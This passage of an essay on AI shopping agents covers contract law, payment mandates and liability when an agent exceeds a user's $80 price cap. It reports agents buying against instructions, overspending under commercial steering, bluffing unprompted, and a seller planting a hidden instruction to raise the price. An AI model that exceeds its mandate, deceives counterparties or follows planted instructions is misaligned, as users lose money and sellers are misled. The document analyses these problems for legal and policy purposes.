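| The user keeps the bicycle after learning the price | User owes $95 | User probably owes $95 |

The seller who knew of the cap loses in both columns because, under contract law, the result depends on what the other side could reasonably understand. A seller who has read "my agent can't pay more than $80" can't reasonably treat a message offering $95 as the user's decision.

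The usual starting point is to treat the program as a tool, but that may not work in every case. Unlike a typewriter, a program can choose between thirty sellers or misread an instruction. The rules for human agents don't fit well either. As Desai and Riedl point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, those rules assume an agent who has consented to the job and fears liability. A program hasn't consented and doesn't fear liability, and a disappointed seller can't collect damages from it as they could from a human agent.

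Courts have so far been reluctant to let companies blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the airline lost because it was careless about the accuracy of its website, so the case doesn't settle whether a program that breaks its instructions can bind its user to a contract.

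A 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, comes closer. After a fault on a trading platform, programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the trades. It argued that the contracts were void because one side had made an obvious mistake. Since no human had been involved in the trades, the court asked what the programmer on the winning side had known or believed when writing the program. It found that he hadn't been trying to exploit such a mistake, and the platform lost. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer may never have thought about the prices it negotiates.

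### Statutes on electronic agents

American statutes have covered automated contracts for about 25 years. Every state except New York has adopted the model *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. Under Michigan's version of UETA, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two programs can form a contract even if nobody "was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed to.

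The user therefore can't avoid the $95 price merely by proving that they never saw it. But UETA only removes an objection to contracts made by machines. It leaves other questions to ordinary contract law, including what happens when a program exceeds a limit the seller didn't know about. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they predicted in the official comments that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously. They left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

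UETA also lets a person cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's program and the program gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This clearly helps a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page, but it is less clear whether it helps a user whose own agent made the mistake, because the rule refers to an error by the individual.

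The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 2024, is a newer template for national laws. It lets two parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action a program's output is. Without such an agreement, the output counts as the action of the person who uses the program to produce it, even if the result surprises them. The accompanying guide treats liability as a separate question, so other laws decide what that person owes.

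Under an optional article, the seller can't rely on the agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the agent agreed to pay $95 for a bicycle that shops sell for $100, the seller would see nothing odd, so the user's secret $80 cap wouldn't help. At $950, the seller should realize that something has gone wrong. A seller who planted a hidden instruction in the conversation to raise the price would also have trouble claiming surprise. If the user had shown the seller the $80 cap in advance, the seller would know that the user didn't expect $95.

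The guide also mentions trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions. A bicycle marketplace could state in its terms that no agent can bind its user above a displayed cap. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for contracts between businesses for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*). In 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Neither document is binding law.

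Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which discusses the views of the contract scholar David Hoffman, says it is still an open question whether courts can manage with the existing rules. Courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, which gives little guidance to a user who needs to know today whether a $95 deal is binding, and few people will pay a lawyer to argue over $15.

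### Who owes the user loyalty?

A human agent must do more than obey the cap. Under the Restatement, Sam may not take a payment from the seller, use the user's secrets for someone else or secretly represent both sides. The user can consent to such arrangements, but only after Sam discloses the relevant facts.

These duties don't automatically apply to the company behind an AI agent. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explain the gap. The software can't owe duties because it isn't a person. Courts are also unlikely to treat its developer as the user's agent, because the user doesn't directly control what the developer does. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. It would have four parts:

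1. The company must disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. The agent must not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in a way that materially harms the users' interests.
3. The company may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. The agent must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

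The consent requirement resembles an ask-first band set by law. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject requiring approval for every action because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They would start with healthcare and finance, where companies already owe some duties of this kind, so an agent negotiating over a bicycle might not be covered at first.

The brief argues that disclosure alone would not be enough, because users rarely see which options the agent passed over. Private lawsuits would not be enough either. If a developer's commission leads its agent to overspend by $20 on each of 100,000 purchases, users lose $2 million in total, but no single user is likely to notice or has much reason to sue. The brief therefore also asks for a requirement that harmful incidents be reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business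 practices, but its AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

Desai and Riedl prefer to start with the technology. They would have engineers use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and train agents to respect duties such as loyalty. The two approaches can work together, but training is a weak safeguard when the company that trains the agent also earns the commission.

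The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss an earlier draft, which would have forbidden agents to benefit themselves at the user's expense. A rule of this kind would address the overspending described in Holmström's model, but not honest mistakes, such as misreading $80 as $98.

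### How a payment record captures the mandate

Payment companies are trying to give sellers and banks better evidence of what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. It relies on digital signatures, which let anyone check who approved a record and whether it has changed since. Each signed record, which Google calls a "mandate", may contain only some of the user's instructions.

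In the version Google launched in September 2025, a purchase from a bicycle shop would go as follows if the user is present:

1. The user asks the agent for a bicycle, and the agent finds one.
2. The shop lists the exact bicycle, price and delivery terms in a digital cart. It signs the cart, which commits it to those terms.
3. The user checks the cart on their own device and signs it too. This *Cart Mandate* shows exactly which purchase the user approved.
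4. A separate *Payment Mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part, and whether the user was present.

A user who won't be available signs an *Intent Mandate* in advance, such as "a used touring bicycle for at most $80, by Thursday". If the agent finds a match, it can create the Cart Mandate without asking again. So AP2 can handle both a ratification requirement and authority given in advance.

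The card networks add a way to enforce some limits. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, give an agent a *token*, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and under set conditions. If the token has an $80 limit, the network can decline a $95 charge whatever the agent has told the seller. In October 2025, Visa introduced a protocol that helps shops distinguish approved agents from other bots. But the network can't detect from a $78 payment to a bicycle shop that the agent bought a racing bicycle instead of the touring bicycle the user wanted.

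Without such links between records, a dispute can remain unresolved even if everyone tells the truth. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge. The shop may have accepted a login permission that the user granted weeks earlier, while the instruction for this task never left the provider's system.

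Aashis Luitel argues that the user's instruction has to accompany the purchase. The provider would turn the request into specific limits, show them to the user for approval and sign the result. Each company would then check those limits before acting. The provider could mistranslate the request, for example by turning "$80 for the bicycle" into a limit that leaves out delivery. If the user approves the wrong version without reading it closely, the signature proves that they authorized something they didn't want.

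### Who pays when the record shows a mistake

AP2's records can prove that the user authorized $80 and the agent paid $95, but who bears the cost depends on contracts, the card network's rules and consumer law.

Under US federal law, cardholders owe at most $50 for unauthorized use of a credit card. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. A user who linked a card to an agent and received the bicycle it bought has a weak claim that the purchase was unauthorized. The rule for debit cards and bank transfers is stricter for consumers. A consumer who gives someone else the means to pay from their account is generally responsible for what that person spends until the consumer tells the bank to stop those payments. Both laws refer to a person, so how they apply to an AI agent is uncertain. If the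 agent is merely a tool, a bank can argue that the user made the payment.

Banks have reason to press this argument. They may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's report from a banking conference, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

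There are reasonable arguments for making each of the parties pay for the loss. The user chose the agent and wrote its instructions. The developer is best able to make the agent follow them, and can spread the cost of rare failures over many customers. A seller or bank that received a signed $80 limit and processed a $95 payment anyway could have prevented the loss by checking. A rule that held whoever ignored a visible limit liable would give everyone a reason to check, but it wouldn't protect a user whose limit stayed secret.

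Many agents currently make it impossible to check their authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an agent often logs in with its user's credentials, so the other side sees only the user and can't refuse requests that go beyond the agent's authority. They want agents to carry temporary credentials that identify the user, the company running the agent and the scope of the task. Warner's bill would have NIST, the government's standards agency, identify or develop ways to verify such delegation. But Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require one chain of evidence from the user's request to the final payment.

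### Showing a limit without showing the true one

The user has two reasons to tell the seller about a limit. The seller can't then claim to have reasonably believed that the agent could agree to more, and a limit the seller can see and believe may lower the price. But revealing the user's true limit can cost the user the entire surplus, as it did for the rule-based agent in Liu's benchmark. An Intent Mandate that reads "at most $100" would have the same effect if the agent showed it to the seller before agreeing on a price.

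The user can tell the seller something else. In the table below, the agent again agrees to $95. The agent's cap is $80 except where the user announces $100.

| What the seller learns in advance | Can the user refuse the $95 deal? | Likely effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably not | None |
| "My agent can pay up to $100." | No | The seller asks for close to $100 |
| "My agent can pay up to $80." | Probably | Lower, if the seller believes the cap will hold |
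| "My agent can pay up to $80. Ask me about anything higher." | Probably | Somewhat lower, but the seller may ask |
| "No deal counts until I approve it." | Yes | Little, unless the user is hard to satisfy |
| "A deal counts only if my payment software signs it." | Yes, if the software has the $80 cap and doesn't sign | Little, because the seller doesn't know the cap |

Announcing an $80 cap protects the user and hides the $100, but a seller who would have taken $70 may now hold out for $80. Liu found that some agents revealed how much they could accept without asking the user. The scripted counterparty exploited this too, although Liu didn't count it as a breach of confidentiality. The user might do better to announce a cap only when they would otherwise expect to pay more than the cap.

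A general approval requirement doesn't reveal a figure. It gives the strongest legal protection, as long as the seller hears about it before bargaining starts, which the labor board also expects of unions. But it means the seller can rely less on what the agent agrees to, so the seller may hold back a final concession for the user or sell to someone who can commit at once.

Requiring a signature from the payment software avoids some of that delay, because the software can sign an acceptable deal within seconds. The seller knows a signature is required but doesn't know the user's price cap. The software should check each offer before the agent sends it. Otherwise, if the agent agrees to $95 and the software doesn't sign, the seller learns that the cap is below $95. The user also has to tell the seller about the signature requirement where the seller will see it, because a limit in the agent's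 private settings doesn't change what the seller can reasonably believe about the agent's authority.

### Inventing a limit

It would be simpler to give the agent authority up to $100 and have it say that it can't go above $80. The law tolerates some bluffing in negotiations. In the United States, lawyers may not knowingly make false statements of material fact to the other side, but their professional rules generally don't count what they say about a client's willingness to accept a deal as a statement of material fact.

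A false claim about authority can go beyond permissible bargaining. In 2006, the American Bar Association's ethics committee gave an example similar to Schelling's board of directors. Suppose a board has authorized its lawyer to settle for more than $50. The lawyer may state a bargaining position by saying that the client doesn't wish to pay more than $50, but may not falsely say that the board has formally rejected any higher figure.

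The same distinction works for the bicycle.

| What the agent says | What is true | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "We'd like to pay no more than $80." | The user would pay $100 if necessary | Yes |
| "I can't agree to more than $80 without asking." | The user set that rule this morning | Yes |
| "I can't agree to more than $80." | The agent can agree to $100 | No |
| "My user's partner has refused to pay more than $80." | There is no partner | No |

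The general law of misrepresentation may apply to a shopping agent, even though the lawyers' rules don't. A person can often cancel a contract if a false statement of fact persuaded them to sign it and they were justified in relying on it. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to get a higher rent. A seller deceived by an invented cap has a weaker case, because they could have refused $80 and waited for another buyer, and they may find it hard to prove that the lie changed their decision. A lawsuit over $15 is unlikely anyway.

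Pan and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes bluff without being told to. A user whose agent lies can't count on blaming the program. Under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system doesn't excuse a party from following the law. Fraud requires intent, so a user who never asked for the lie may avoid a finding of fraud, but even an innocent false statement can let the other side cancel the deal if it was important enough.

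The ethical case for bluffing is that both sides expect it. Two used-car dealers who tell each other "that's my final offer" deceive nobody. But someone selling one bicycle may believe the agent, especially if the marketplace advertises that its agents follow fixed rules. The lie also makes other users' real price caps harder to believe. Companies are still working out what limits to set. According to Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026), Anthropic has been asking law firms how they represent a client without crushing the other side.

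The user can usually make the claim true instead. One sentence in the mandate can set a real $80 cap and require approval for anything above it. The agent can then truthfully say that it can't go higher without approval, though it still can't say that the user never will.

An invented cap can also cause trouble when the agent abandons it. A seller who has heard "I have no authority above $80" has reason to doubt a later offer of $95. A careful seller will ask the user to confirm, and the user must then give up the bluff or lose the bicycle. A seller who doesn't ask may be unable to enforce the deal.
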